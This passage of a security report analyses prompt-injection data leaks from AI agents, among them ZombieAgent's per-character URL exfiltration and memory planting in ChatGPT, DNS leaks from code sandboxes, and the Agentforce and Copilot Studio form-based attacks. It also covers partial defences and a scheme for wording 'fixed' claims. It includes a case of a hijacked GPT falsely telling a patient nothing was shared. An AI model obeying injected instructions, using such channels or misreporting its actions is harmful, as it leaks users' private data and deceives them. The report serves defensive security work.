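Radware (2025) announced ShadowLeak on 18 September and reported a successor, *ZombieAgent*, to OpenAI eight days later. In this attack, the attacker's email lists complete URLs, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. ChatGPT spells out the stolen text by opening the matching URLs in order. It never alters a URL, so it complies with OpenAI's rule.

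The rule controlled what ChatGPT could write into an address, but ZombieAgent sent the data through ChatGPT's choice of address. With n addresses to choose from, each request can carry up to log₂(n) bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A list of 26 letters gives about 4.7 bits per request, and Radware's full list of 37 characters gives about 5.2. Over k requests, the maximum is k × log₂(n) bits.

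The table shows the fewest requests that could carry a six-digit login code (about 19.9 bits) or 40 random characters from Radware's list (about 208 bits).

| Addresses to choose from | Bits per request | Requests for a six-digit code | Requests for 40 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 20 | 209 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 6 | 63 |
| 26 | 4.7 | 5 | 45 |
| 37 | 5.2 | 4 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2 | 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1 | 11 |

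Reaching some of these minimums would require the model to re-encode the data without mistakes. ZombieAgent used the simpler method of sending one request per character, so a six-digit code would take six requests.

OpenAI's rule made it much slower to steal a mailbox but gave little protection to a password or login code. A single address composed by the model can hold a whole sentence, while a choice from Radware's list reveals one character. A longer list helps the attacker only slightly, since doubling the number of addresses adds just one bit per request.

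ZombieAgent also got around a rule about ChatGPT's long-term memory. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat that had already used Connectors, the feature that reaches Gmail and other outside accounts. The rule was presumably meant to keep planted instructions away from private accounts, but Radware found that ChatGPT could still use memory first and Connectors afterward. A shared file could plant an instruction in memory that made ChatGPT read the attacker's email before answering each of the user's messages.

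OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December, 81 days after the report, and Radware (2026) announced it on 8 January. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, the agent would no longer open links from emails unless those links were already publicly known.

### OpenAI's check against known addresses

OpenAI explained this approach in a 2026 paper, "Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents". As Embrace The Red describes it, OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that visits web pages and records their addresses. ChatGPT may open any address that the crawler has recorded or that the user typed into the current chat. It treats an address it has made up as unsafe.

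OpenAI's earlier rule depended on how ChatGPT had obtained a URL, so an attacker could satisfy it by supplying a ready-made URL. The newer check also rejects ready-made URLs that the crawler has never encountered.

ChatGPT can still choose among addresses that pass the check. In 2023, Rehberger described a leak that used one address per letter, and he says it remains possible, as OpenAI's paper acknowledges. To cover the letters and digits, the attacker needs 36 pages that are already in OpenAI's index, and a large blog probably has that many. Rehberger adds that someone could use thousands of pages to build a larger vocabulary. With 4,096 pages, each request could stand for one of 4,096 words, which is 12 bits.

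He suggests that ChatGPT should not open the same address twice in one session, or should reuse a stored copy of the page for a few minutes. If ChatGPT opened each page at most once, an attacker with 36 pages would receive one of about 10⁴² possible sequences of visits. A session of any length could then reveal no more than about 140 bits, or 27 random characters.

ZombieAgent's design already partly avoids this limit. To keep the characters in order, Radware's list had a separate version of each address for each position in the text. Ten characters needed 360 addresses, not counting those for the space character, and ChatGPT never had to open any of them twice. But if OpenAI combined the limit with its index check, the attacker would need 360 indexed pages for ten characters and 3,600 for a hundred. An instruction planted in ChatGPT's memory could reduce the number of pages needed by continuing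 the theft in the user's next session.

Rehberger calls the check a significant improvement but not a complete solution. He worries that some OpenAI developers won't know about it and will release features that don't use it. His worry has precedent, since ShadowLeak went through a tool that url_safe, the older check, did not cover. He also notes that OpenAI's check addresses only the exfiltration channel, not prompt injection.

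OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode is stricter in one respect. It limits ChatGPT to stored copies of web pages, so ChatGPT's choice of page sends no signal to the attacker's server.

### A leak through DNS lookups

ChatGPT can also write and run code, in an environment that OpenAI designed to have no direct access to the internet. The security company Check Point found that programs there could still look up domain names. These lookups use the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name such as example.com into a server's numerical address, and they usually reach a server that the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore read any data that a program puts in front of the domain name. A check on web addresses does not apply because the program never opens a web page.

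Check Point demonstrated the leak with a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can build and share. This one acted as a personal doctor. When a user uploaded lab results and asked for advice, the attacker's server received the patient's identity and the model's medical assessment, while ChatGPT told the user it had shared nothing. ChatGPT normally asks for approval before it sends data to an outside service, but OpenAI's safeguards did not treat a lookup as sending data. The attacker could also send commands back through the same route and take control of the code environment.

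A domain name can be up to 253 characters long, so a single lookup can carry far more than a ZombieAgent request. But Check Point's attack needed more help from the victim, who had to paste in the attacker's prompt or open the attacker's GPT. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem on its own. It closed the route on 20 February 2026, and Check Point knew of no real attacks that used it.

The program could leak data because OpenAI had blocked ordinary connections but left in place a service that programmers rarely think of as a connection. Complete isolation would have prevented the leak. The sandbox in Microsoft's Copilot, which Cato broke later that year, also let traffic through despite a promise that none would enter or leave.

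### ForcedLeak, PipeLeak and SalesBleed

Salesforce's main product is a database of a company's customers and sales, and agents built on Agentforce can read and use those records. Many companies have a Web-to-Lead form on their website where potential customers ("leads") enter their details. The form saves these directly to the database, so anyone on the internet can write text that an agent will later read.

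The security company Noma reported ForcedLeak, the first of three leaks through this form, on 28 July 2025. When an employee asked the agent about a new lead, the agent followed instructions in the form and put other leads' email addresses into an image URL. In *ForcedLeak*, Willison (2025) calls the leak a classic case of the lethal trifecta. Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, but it had let one of those domains expire. According to The Hacker News (2025), the domain was for sale for $5.

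Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce secured the expired domain and began to enforce a list called Trusted URLs. By 8 September, agents could no longer send output to addresses outside the list, according to *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* (Apostol, 2025). Securing the domain alone would have stopped Noma's attack, but Trusted URLs also covered domains that no researcher had used yet.

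In April 2026, another security company, Capsule, published PipeLeak, an attack that used the same form but had the agent send the records out by email. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) reports that, according to Capsule, Salesforce's fix covered web addresses but not email. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, said his team found no limit on how much the agent would send. The employee who had asked about the lead saw no sign of the leak.

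According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the email route "configuration-specific" because customers could require a person to approve the agent's actions. Paz replied that a system in which a person approves every operation is "not really an agent". Claw Times reports that after VentureBeat's article appeared, Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that agents' emails now needed approval by default.

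The approval requirement didn't cover the next leak because it involved no email. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, describes SalesBleed, which Zenity Labs reported to Salesforce in June and published in September. The attack again began with the Web-to-Lead form, but this time the data left through DNS, using techniques that got past Trusted URLs. Software looks up a domain name before it requests a page, so data in the name can escape even if the page is never requested. Salesforce fixed the bypass on 18 August.

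PipeLeak and SalesBleed revealed different problems with the ForcedLeak repair. PipeLeak used email, which Trusted URLs was never meant to control, so it showed that the repair's scope was too narrow. SalesBleed showed that Trusted URLs didn't reliably stop data from leaving through links, which it was meant to do. Poireault describes the control as redaction, which suggests that Salesforce removed untrusted addresses from the agent's text. If so, the filter could miss an address it didn't recognise, as Microsoft's link filter did in EchoLeak.

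The entry point, a public contact form, remained open. Zenity had already used similar forms in August 2025 to attack Einstein, another Salesforce AI product, in a demonstration called Prompt Mines. Zenity writes that the planted instructions could corrupt or manipulate customer records. A business can't close its contact form without losing potential customers, and the model could not distinguish legitimate data from malicious instructions, according to Noma's report, quoted in Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce's repairs therefore concentrated on how data left the system.

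### ShareLeak and the missing CVE number

Capsule found a vulnerability closely similar to PipeLeak, called ShareLeak, in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents. The attacker wrote instructions in the comment field of a public SharePoint form. Copilot Studio joined the comment to the agent's own instructions, and the agent then collected customer data from SharePoint and emailed it to the attacker through Outlook.

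In Capsule's tests, Microsoft's safety system flagged the request as suspicious, but the data still got out. Software meant to stop leaks of sensitive data did not block it either, because the agent had permission to use Outlook. The passage in VentureBeat describes tests of the unpatched product, although the headline could suggest that the data escaped after the patch. Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026.

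A week later, Microsoft published CVE-2026-21520 with a severity score of 7.5. MITRE's official record, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), classifies the flaw as command injection in a hosted service but does not explain what the patch changed. Microsoft may have separated form comments from the agent's instructions, restricted what the agent could send through Outlook, or done something else. VentureBeat still advised administrators to limit agents' outgoing email to their own organisation.

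Copilot Studio had leaked before. In February 2025, Zenity found that outsiders could use prompt injection to take over agents that accepted messages from anyone. According to Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, Microsoft patched that attack, but nine months after Zenity's report, Capsule got in through a form. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* warns that any untrusted source connected to an agent can carry an injection.

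Microsoft assigned a CVE number to an injection in an agent-building platform. Capsule called this "highly unusual", but Microsoft had published one for EchoLeak about seven months earlier, in line with its 2024 policy on critical cloud flaws. Salesforce had issued neither a CVE number nor an advisory for PipeLeak when VentureBeat published its article.

Salesforce's phrase "configuration-specific" suggests the company may have reasoned that a leak a setting could have prevented was the customer's responsibility rather than a flaw in Agentforce. The CVE rules give that argument little support, because they recommend a CVE number when customers have to act and allow one for some insecure defaults. Salesforce's customers had to turn on the approval step themselves, and the company later changed that default.

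Both attacks started with a public form and ended with an authorised email, so the two vendors' decisions reflect their disclosure practices more than the flaws. Salesforce at least told customers in a press statement that emails now needed approval, but the official record Microsoft gave its customers did not describe the repair.

### Blocking a pattern or controlling all outgoing traffic

OpenAI's ban on altered addresses blocked only one pattern, and Radware reported a way around it less than two months after the fix. The ban on using Connectors before memory was just as narrow. Such a patch works until someone finds another way to get the same result, and researchers can study the patch for a good idea of where to look.

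A more ambitious patch enforces a rule on everything that leaves the system. OpenAI's index check and Salesforce's Trusted URLs partly do this, because they apply even to web addresses that nobody has used in an attack yet, but they don't cover some other routes, such as email. A rule for all outgoing traffic would work best at a single exit through which every image request, DNS lookup, email and tool call had to pass. If that exit blocked everything by default, a new feature couldn't send data out until someone allowed it to. Rehberger's worry about developers who don't know about a check would then matter less, because a feature built without regard to the rule would fail to connect instead of leaking data.

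The vendor also has to decide what to check before data leaves. The simplest check is whether the destination is approved, but this is a weak safeguard. The owner of an approved domain can let it expire, as in ForcedLeak, and an approved service can relay data elsewhere, as Teams and Bing did for Copilot. Email is even harder to restrict, because a sales agent has to write to leads and an attacker can become a lead by filling in the form. Even if the agent could write only to people in the customer database, it could still send the attacker the whole database.

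Controls at the exit would therefore have to depend on who may see each piece of data. A lead could receive an answer to their own question but not other leads' records. FIDES, the Microsoft research design that labels data, has a policy of this kind. Its other policy, which restricts consequential actions influenced by untrusted text, could have stopped ZombieAgent if opening a web page counted as consequential.

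Such a rule would also block some useful requests. Someone who asks an assistant to check the opening hours of a restaurant named in a private email wants it to use that name in a web search, which reveals part of the email to the search engine. A vendor that allows this has to accept a small leak or ask the user each time. OpenAI's index check is a compromise. It has an advantage over a list of banned patterns because security researchers can calculate roughly how much data can still get past it.

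### Evidence that a broader rule lasts

Testers could check a rule about all outgoing traffic by running two copies of an assistant whose mailboxes differ only in one login code, and giving both the same injected email. To remove the effect of chance, they would replace the model with a script that follows every instruction, as Zhou and colleagues did with their agent. They would then record all traffic leaving the vendor's servers and the user's browser. If the recordings differ in a way an attacker could observe, the attacker could learn something about the login code.

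This test would have exposed ZombieAgent even though each address it used was harmless by itself. It would also have exposed the DNS leak if the script had run code, because the recording would include lookups that OpenAI's safeguards ignored. The testers would have to think of actions for the script to try, but would not need to know in advance which ones leaked. They would also need the vendor's help, since outsiders can't record traffic inside OpenAI's or Salesforce's systems.

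Later attacks would also be evidence of whether a channel has stayed closed, if the vendor had stated what its rule covered. If an attacker got ChatGPT to open a newly composed address containing a sentence from a private email, the index check would have failed. A slow leak through 36 indexed pages would not show that the check had failed, because OpenAI has already acknowledged that such leaks are possible.

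New features are probably the hardest case, because a rule can hold for years in the products it was written for and still be missing from the next one. The vendor could run the paired test on each new feature before release and publish how many features failed. If new features kept passing without special work by their developers, that would be good evidence that the rule applied to the whole system.

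## How older classes of flaw were closed or lived with

Attackers return to flaws even in ordinary programs, where engineers can remove the faulty code completely. So although Copilot, ChatGPT and Agentforce all leaked again after their vendors repaired them, those leaks aren't enough to show that patches can't work while a model still follows instructions in text from strangers.

### How often patched flaws return

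Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, tracks zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor has a patch. Stone (2022) counted 18 of them from January to mid-June 2022. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched, and four of those nine were variants of zero-days from 2021. In another post, Stone (2022) reports that variants of patched flaws made up 25 percent of zero-days in 2020. They made up 17 of 41, or 41 percent, in all of 2022, according to Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild*.

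The repairs failed in several ways. For one flaw in Windows and another in Chromium, the code behind Google's browser, developers blocked the path the sample exploit took but left the underlying error, and attackers reached it by a different path. A repair to Apple's iOS checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small. In WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, developers completely fixed a flaw in 2013 but accidentally undid the repair in 2016, and attackers were exploiting it by 2022. The route through Bing in Copilot could have survived for similar reasons.

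These percentages are shares of exploited zero-days, not of patches, so they don't show how often patches fail. They do show that variants are common even where a complete repair is possible, so Copilot's record alone can't prove that its root cause is unpatchable. Copilot differs in the remedy available. Stone thought that more thorough patches and regression tests, which check that old flaws haven't returned, could have prevented at least half of the zero-days in her count. Microsoft could do the same for Copilot's channels, but it has no thorough patch for the model's tendency to follow instructions.

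### SQL injection and the parameterised query

An online shop might look up a customer's orders by pasting a name from a web form into a command in SQL, the language that most databases use. For a customer called O'Brien, the command would be:

`SELECT total FROM orders WHERE customer = 'O'Brien'`

The database treats the second quotation mark as the end of the name, reads the rest as part of the command, and reports an error. An attacker can exploit this by typing a quotation mark followed by more SQL, such as a condition that is true of every order. The shop then displays everyone's orders.

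With a parameterised query, the shop sends this command and supplies the name separately:

`SELECT total FROM orders WHERE customer = ?`

The database works out the structure of the command before it uses the name, so the name can only be a value to compare with the customer column, however an attacker words it. The database itself has not changed and still runs any command it receives. Developers removed the flaw by passing the outside text in a form that the database never reads as a command, but language models have no equivalent input.

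The remedy protects only the queries that use it. A programmer can bring the flaw back by pasting user input into a single command. The question mark can also stand only for a value, not for the name of a table or column. If a page lets users choose how to sort results, the developer has to build that part of the command as text and should accept only choices from a fixed list. Even input that one part of a program stored safely can cause an injection if another part later pastes it into a new command.

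SQL injection peaked around 2010, according to David C, more than a decade after people first described it. Parameterised queries had existed for years by then, but few websites had dealt with the risk. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches, and he now considers the flaw rare in websites. Nobody disputes calling a new case "fixed" once the developer has replaced the faulty query, because rewording the attack will not get around the change.

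### Memory errors and the move to safer languages

In C and C++, the programmer must keep every read and write within the memory set aside for it. A mistake can let an attacker overwrite other data and sometimes take control of the program. Google (2024) describes how the software industry spent decades dealing with such errors without removing their cause.

Vendors began by patching each error after someone reported it, then added mitigations that make errors harder to exploit. A stack canary, for example, is a value stored next to important data, and the program stops if the value has changed. Such checks use computing time whenever the program runs. Later, developers used fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it. Google says that fuzzing treats the symptoms of unsafe memory and that attackers still find flaws in heavily fuzzed code.

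Around 2019, the team behind Android, Google's phone operating system, began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages. One of them, Rust, prevents most memory errors through checks made before and while a program runs. The team left most of the old C and C++ in place. Memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20 percent for the first time in 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, according to ThreatDown, and Google projected 36 for 2024.

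The fall was so steep because old code becomes safer as people find and repair its flaws. Google models the density of flaws after t years as the original density times e^(−t/λ), where λ is the average lifetime of a flaw. With an average lifetime of 2.5 years, five-year-old code should have about 7.4 (e²) times fewer flaws per line than new code. Lifetimes from a wider study of open-source software give a factor of 3.4. So once a team stops adding unsafe code, most of the danger disappears even if it doesn't rewrite the old code.

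Rust also allows blocks marked "unsafe", in which programmers can do things the compiler can't check. These blocks make up about 4 percent of Android's Rust. One of them, in an image decoder, contained an error that would have let data run past the end of its memory. Google caught the error before release, and Android's memory allocator, which places guard areas around large memory allocations, would have made it impossible to exploit. Google still assigned it CVE-2025-48530, partly to make sure the patch received priority.

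That was the only potential memory vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. One case is a small sample, but even if the expected number were 5.6, the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval, the density would be about 1.1 per million, still some 900 times lower. Researchers have had less time to search the Rust code, so the real gap may be smaller.

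The old code still has flaws. Google fixed 85 flaws in Android in December 2026, according to RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2* (2026). One of them could make a video decoder write outside its memory and let an attacker run code. Google had no reports of anyone exploiting the flaws.

Prompt injection has gone through similar stages. Vendors patch leaks, train models, add classifiers, and use automated attackers to find new attacks. CaMeL and similar designs are the closest equivalent of a memory-safe language, because they restrict in advance what a program can do. Older flaws also became rarer as code aged. That may happen in the ordinary code around an assistant, such as its link filters, if the vendor leaves that code unchanged, but it doesn't happen in the model, because vendors replace it every few months.

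### Why processors leak through Spectre

Researchers disclosed Spectre, a class of attacks on processors, in 2018. A processor spends much of its time waiting for data, so it predicts which instructions a program will run next and works ahead. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the work, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data. A program can detect those traces by measuring how quickly the processor fetches different items.

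In variant 1, the victim's program checks that a position in a list is valid before reading it. The attacker causes the processor to predict that the check will succeed, so the processor briefly reads beyond the list, where there may be a secret. The check then fails and the program never receives the secret, but the contents of the cache now depend on it. In variant 2, the attacker trains the part of the processor that predicts where a program will jump next, so that the processor briefly runs a piece of the victim's code that the attacker has chosen.

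Every step of a Spectre attack follows the processor's design. Chipmakers could remove the cause by building processors that don't run instructions on a guess, but these would be much slower. The problem also extends beyond a few companies. *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026) tested all commercially available RISC-V processors that can run instructions out of order and found them vulnerable to a range of Spectre attacks. Many people had thought these processors were too simple to attack.

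Some CVE numbers for Spectre cover a whole attack method, while others cover a single gap in the defenses. The original variants are CVE-2017-5753 and CVE-2017-5715, and a form of variant 1 from 2019 has its own number. But Red Hat's *CVE-2026-68269* covers one missing safeguard in a Linux graphics driver, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-23354* covers a safeguard that fails if its result is briefly stored in memory. A count of CVEs would mix the two kinds, as with GitLab Duo.

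### Eight years of Spectre defences

Most defences against variant 2 clean the processor's predictions or separate those of ordinary programs from those of the kernel, the core of the operating system. In *TONTOU*, Trujillo and Yan trace how researchers bypassed these defences one after another.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Retpoline | Replaces predicted jumps with return instructions that send wrong guesses into a harmless loop | Retbleed |
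| jmp2ret (AMD) | Sends every return through one place, which the kernel cleans on entry | Inception |
| Safe-RET (AMD) | Sets up a harmless prediction just before each return | Interrupt injection (2026) |
| Enhanced IBRS (Intel) | Separates the predictions of programs and kernel in hardware | Branch History Injection; Branch Privilege Injection (2025) |
| Clearing or isolating branch history (Intel) | Stops a program's past jumps from influencing the kernel's predictions | Training Solo (2025); interrupt injection (2026) |

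Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, in *Branch Privilege Injection*, found a flaw in the hardware defence itself. The predictor receives some updates late, so a prediction produced by an ordinary program can arrive after the processor has switched to the kernel and get the kernel's label. Xen (2025), which makes software for running several virtual machines on one computer, told its users that there was no software mitigation and that they needed Intel's microcode, an update to the processor's internal instructions. In August 2025, the Linux kernel documentation gained a page on another attack, VMScape.

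Interrupt injection, which Trujillo and Yan presented in August 2026, exploits the delay between cleaning a prediction and using it. In AMD's Safe-RET, these steps are only two instructions apart. An attacker's program sets a timer to interrupt the kernel between them, and the interrupt contaminates the prediction again. On an AMD Zen 2 processor with all the default defences on, the attack read the kernel's memory at 5.47 bytes per second with about 92 percent accuracy. It found the file of password hashes in five of ten attempts.

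AMD planned a patch for Linux, which The Hacker News (2026) dates to June, about four months after the report. In *TONTOU* (2026), Intel describes the behaviour as related to attacks that its guidance already addresses. It plans no more guidance and says it has seen no complete real-world attack on its processors. Trujillo and Yan reply that the guidance never mentions interrupts and that Linux's default defences don't stop the technique. Arm told them that it doesn't actively protect against this kind of leak.

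The obvious repair is to clean the predictions again after each interrupt. According to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*, this looks workable on AMD processors but could make the attack more reliable on Intel's. Blocking interrupts during the delay would probably slow the computer too much.

Performance overhead has shaped these defences from the start. For Branch Privilege Injection, researchers measured a slowdown of up to 2.7 percent from Intel's microcode and 1.6 to 8.3 percent from software alternatives they tried, according to HotHardware's *Intel CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short*. Intel's *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) says the effect on standard benchmarks was within normal variation. *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, 2022) found that newer processors with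 hardware fixes for several attacks of this type had cut the overhead tenfold for work that relies heavily on the operating system, though the overhead for JavaScript programs had barely changed.

Some engineers prefer to limit what a processor's wrong guess can reach. *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2022) argues that complete protection by flushing the processor's stores and pausing neighbouring cores would be unacceptably slow. It proposes address space isolation instead, which keeps secrets out of the memory available to the processor during risky work. Architectural fixes for prompt injection also work by limiting what an error can reach.

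### What Linux reports about each flaw

Linux keeps a text file for each flaw of this kind so that administrators can check their machine's status. *Spectre Side Channels*, in the Linux kernel documentation, lists the possible entries, none of which is "fixed". "Not affected" means that the processor doesn't have the flaw, and "Vulnerable" means that a needed protection is missing. "Mitigation" means that the processor has the flaw and Linux is using a defence, which the entry names, as in "Mitigation: Retpolines".

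The entry depends on the processor, the kernel and the microcode. If Linux needs a microcode update that the machine doesn't have, it reports the machine as vulnerable. The file for variant 2 also gives the state of several protections, so it can show an active defence and still list the machine as vulnerable to Branch History Injection. The entry "Mitigation: None" is badly worded, since it means the machine is vulnerable.

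When Linux lists a flaw as "Mitigation", it names the defence that is on, but that defence may not stop every attack. For variant 1, developers protect each risky piece of kernel code as they find it, and according to the documentation there is "no guarantee" that they have covered all possible attacks. The Zen 2 machine that Trujillo and Yan attacked had its defences on, so Linux would have listed it as mitigated while their program was reading the password file.

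Even so, these entries are more informative than the public record for EchoLeak, in which Microsoft used "mitigated" without naming a defence. A Linux administrator who reads about an attack on retpolines can check whether a machine relies on them, but Copilot customers have no similar record to check when they read about an attack through Bing.

### Models with built-in separation

If a language model could reliably distinguish instructions from data, prompt injection could be handled the way SQL injection was. Egor Zverev and colleagues found that no model they tested reliably did this, and that neither careful prompts nor extra training solved the problem. In a later paper, *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) therefore changed how the model represents its input.

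A language model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. In an ordinary model, the word "delete" has the same embedding in the user's request as in a stranger's email. ASIDE splits the embedding of each data token, such as those in the email, into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The application chooses which tokens to rotate based on where the text came from, so an attacker can't make an email count as instructions by typing a marker into it. So that existing models could learn to use the difference, the researchers then trained them on ordinary tasks, with no examples of attacks.

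The test for separation places an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first position and ignores it in the second. ASIDE raised the score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with models that had the same training and ordinary markers. Usefulness changed little.

It also reduced indirect injection, but not to zero. Averaged over six models, the attack success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one benchmark and from 45 to 36 percent on another. Results varied widely by model. On the second benchmark, the rate fell from 45.3 to 7.6 percent for Qwen3 8B but rose from 45.3 to 50.2 percent for Llama 2 7B.

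One experiment shows that the rotation itself helped, because the model followed the injected text almost twice as often when the researchers gave that text ordinary embeddings instead of rotated ones. Another result suggests why the method falls short. A simple classifier could perfectly tell data from instructions using the model's internal numbers from the start of processing, yet the model still followed some of the injected instructions. Nothing forced the model to act on that distinction, whereas a database must treat the values in a parameterised query as data.

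Related methods have the same limitation. StruQ and SecAlign train models to resist injected commands, and ISE adds a learned offset to the embeddings instead of rotating them as ASIDE does. Zverev and colleagues found that ISE did not consistently improve separation. They tested ASIDE only on fairly small models, in single exchanges, with standard attacks not adapted to it. Nasr and colleagues broke most of twelve published defences by adapting their attacks, so results against standard attacks can't show that a method would hold against a determined attacker.

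### Which history prompt injection resembles

At the level of the model, prompt injection most resembles Spectre. In both cases the flaw comes from the behaviour that makes the component useful. An assistant has to let outside text influence its answers, just as a fast processor has to run instructions speculatively. Vendors contain the damage from both with several partial defences, and researchers keep finding gaps in those defences.

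The comparison understates the danger of prompt injection in some ways. A Spectre attacker usually needs to run a program on the victim's machine, while an attacker targeting an assistant may only need to send an email. Interrupt injection leaked about five bytes per second, but a single web address can carry a whole sentence out of an assistant. Spectre attacks only read data, whereas an injected instruction can make an assistant send a resignation letter. But vendors of assistants can change their software much faster than chipmakers can replace hardware, and they can withhold private data from an assistant that reads strangers' text.

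For applications, memory errors are the more useful precedent. A company can build new assistants on designs such as CaMeL while still patching the old ones, as Google did with Rust and C++. Vander Stoep reports that Android's developers also spent about 25 percent less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and had to roll back medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Assistants built on safer designs still complete fewer tasks, so vendors have less reason to switch than Android's developers did.

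A better version of ASIDE could change this assessment, but a lower attack success rate would not be enough. Researchers would need a model in which data can affect the content of an answer but not which actions the model takes, and an explanation of why no wording can get around that limit. The model would also have to withstand attackers who know exactly how it works. A model that met these conditions could protect assistants roughly the way parameterised queries protected databases.

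Some attacks would remain even then. For example, a job applicant can list a false qualification in a CV that contains no instructions for the model to ignore. And if SQL injection is any guide, many products would keep using older models for years after the remedy appeared.

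## How to word and check a claim that an issue is fixed

When a developer replaces a faulty SQL query and calls the flaw fixed, other developers know what that means and how to check it. "Fixed" is much vaguer when the flaw is in an AI assistant. Microsoft could have called EchoLeak fixed once the researchers' email stopped working, or only after blocking the route through Teams, or only after making sure that no stranger's email could cause a leak. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

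### Five claims that "fixed" can make

This report proposes that vendors state which of five claims they are making. The scheme and its names are the report's own, and no standards body has adopted them.

| Claim | What the vendor asserts | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported attack | The attack that the finder reported no longer works | Repeated failures of that attack on the same product and settings | One success with the same attack |
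| Variants | A stated set of variants no longer works | The set, and repeated failures of each variant in it | One success with a variant in the set |
| Channel | Code outside the model has closed a named channel | A description of the rule, a review of the code, and tests that try to force data through the channel | Any private data leaving through that channel |
| Effect | No injected instruction can cause a named effect | A proof or audit that covers every route to the effect and states its assumptions | One case of the effect within those assumptions |
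| Rate | The attack success rate fell from x to y in a stated test | Results from the same test before and after, with the attacker's methods, the number of attempts and the product's settings | A rerun with a clearly different result, or an error in the test |

A vendor can make several of these claims about one repair, but it has to choose the scope of each carefully. The preview in Microsoft 365 Copilot blocked outside images but let data out through a font address. During that leak, the vendor could have truthfully claimed that "outside images cannot load in the preview", but not that "the preview cannot contact outside servers". The narrower claim is easier to defend but less useful to a customer.

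The scope of a vendor's claim also determines whether a later attack refutes it. If Salesforce had claimed only that Trusted URLs controlled web addresses, PipeLeak would not have refuted it, but SalesBleed would have.

An effect claim is harder to support than a channel claim because it covers routes that nobody has thought of yet. For some products, no vendor can make a useful effect claim. For example, the maker of a recruiter's screening model can't show that a hidden line in a CV will never change the verdict, so it can only report how often that happens.

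A claim about how often a particular attacker succeeds remains true when a better attacker succeeds more often, though the claim can become nearly useless. An early version of Gray Swan's Shade had a low success rate against Claude Opus 5, and that rate was still correct after a stronger version succeeded most of the time. But anyone who had shortened the result to "resistant" would have been wrong. In *Unpacking Prompt Injection*, Williams (2026) advises security managers to treat the phrase "prompt-injection resistant" cautiously, since such claims are "narrow and contextual" at best.

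### What vendors' announcements claim

Salesforce said of PipeLeak that it had "remediated the specific scenario described", which is an unusually precise reported-attack claim. The company added that agents' emails now needed approval by default. That comes close to a channel claim, although an employee can still approve a malicious email.

GitLab's statement that the issue is "now mitigated in the latest release" means at most that the reported attack no longer works. Because GitLab gives the version numbers, customers can check this by repeating the attack before and after they upgrade.

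Microsoft's phrase "fully mitigated" can't be classified because the advisory doesn't specify whether Microsoft blocked a set of variants, a channel or every leak of that kind. "Fully" suggests that Microsoft blocked more than one email, but a cautious customer should assume only that the reported attack no longer works. By contrast, Microsoft promised in its documentation that no network traffic would enter or leave Copilot's code sandbox. This was a clear claim about a channel, and Cato refuted it with a single working example.

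Anthropic's system card supports a claim about rates because it compares Fable 5.1 with its predecessor in the same browser test. Anthropic didn't call the problem fixed.

The broadest claim is that the prompt injection in Duo had been fixed, which Legit Security attributed to GitLab. Taken literally, this means that no wording can steer the assistant, and nobody knows how to achieve that. GitLab may have meant only that Legit Security's wording no longer worked.

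### Retests and the search for variants

Whoever found a vulnerability is usually best placed to retest the repair, because they know which details made the attack work. After Superhuman released its first patches, PromptArmor kept looking for problems, and what it found led to another patch. But OpenAI repaired ShadowLeak without telling Radware, so Radware couldn't know when to retest.

A single failed retest is often weak evidence that an issue is fixed. If an attack used to succeed with probability p and nothing has changed, n retests will all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. joaxcar's attack on GitLab Duo worked about one time in three, so a single retest would fail 67 percent of the time even without a repair. Eight failures in a row would bring that probability below 5 percent. The attack on Grok worked in roughly 40 percent of attempts, so six failures in a row would be enough. Finders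 should therefore report the original success rate along with the attack, so that the vendor knows how many retests to run.

Even if the reported attack fails a hundred times, the vendor may only have made a filter recognise that one email, so it is important to search for variants. CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation* warns that a report often describes one path to a flaw when others exist, and tells developers to look for the others before concentrating on the conditions in the report.

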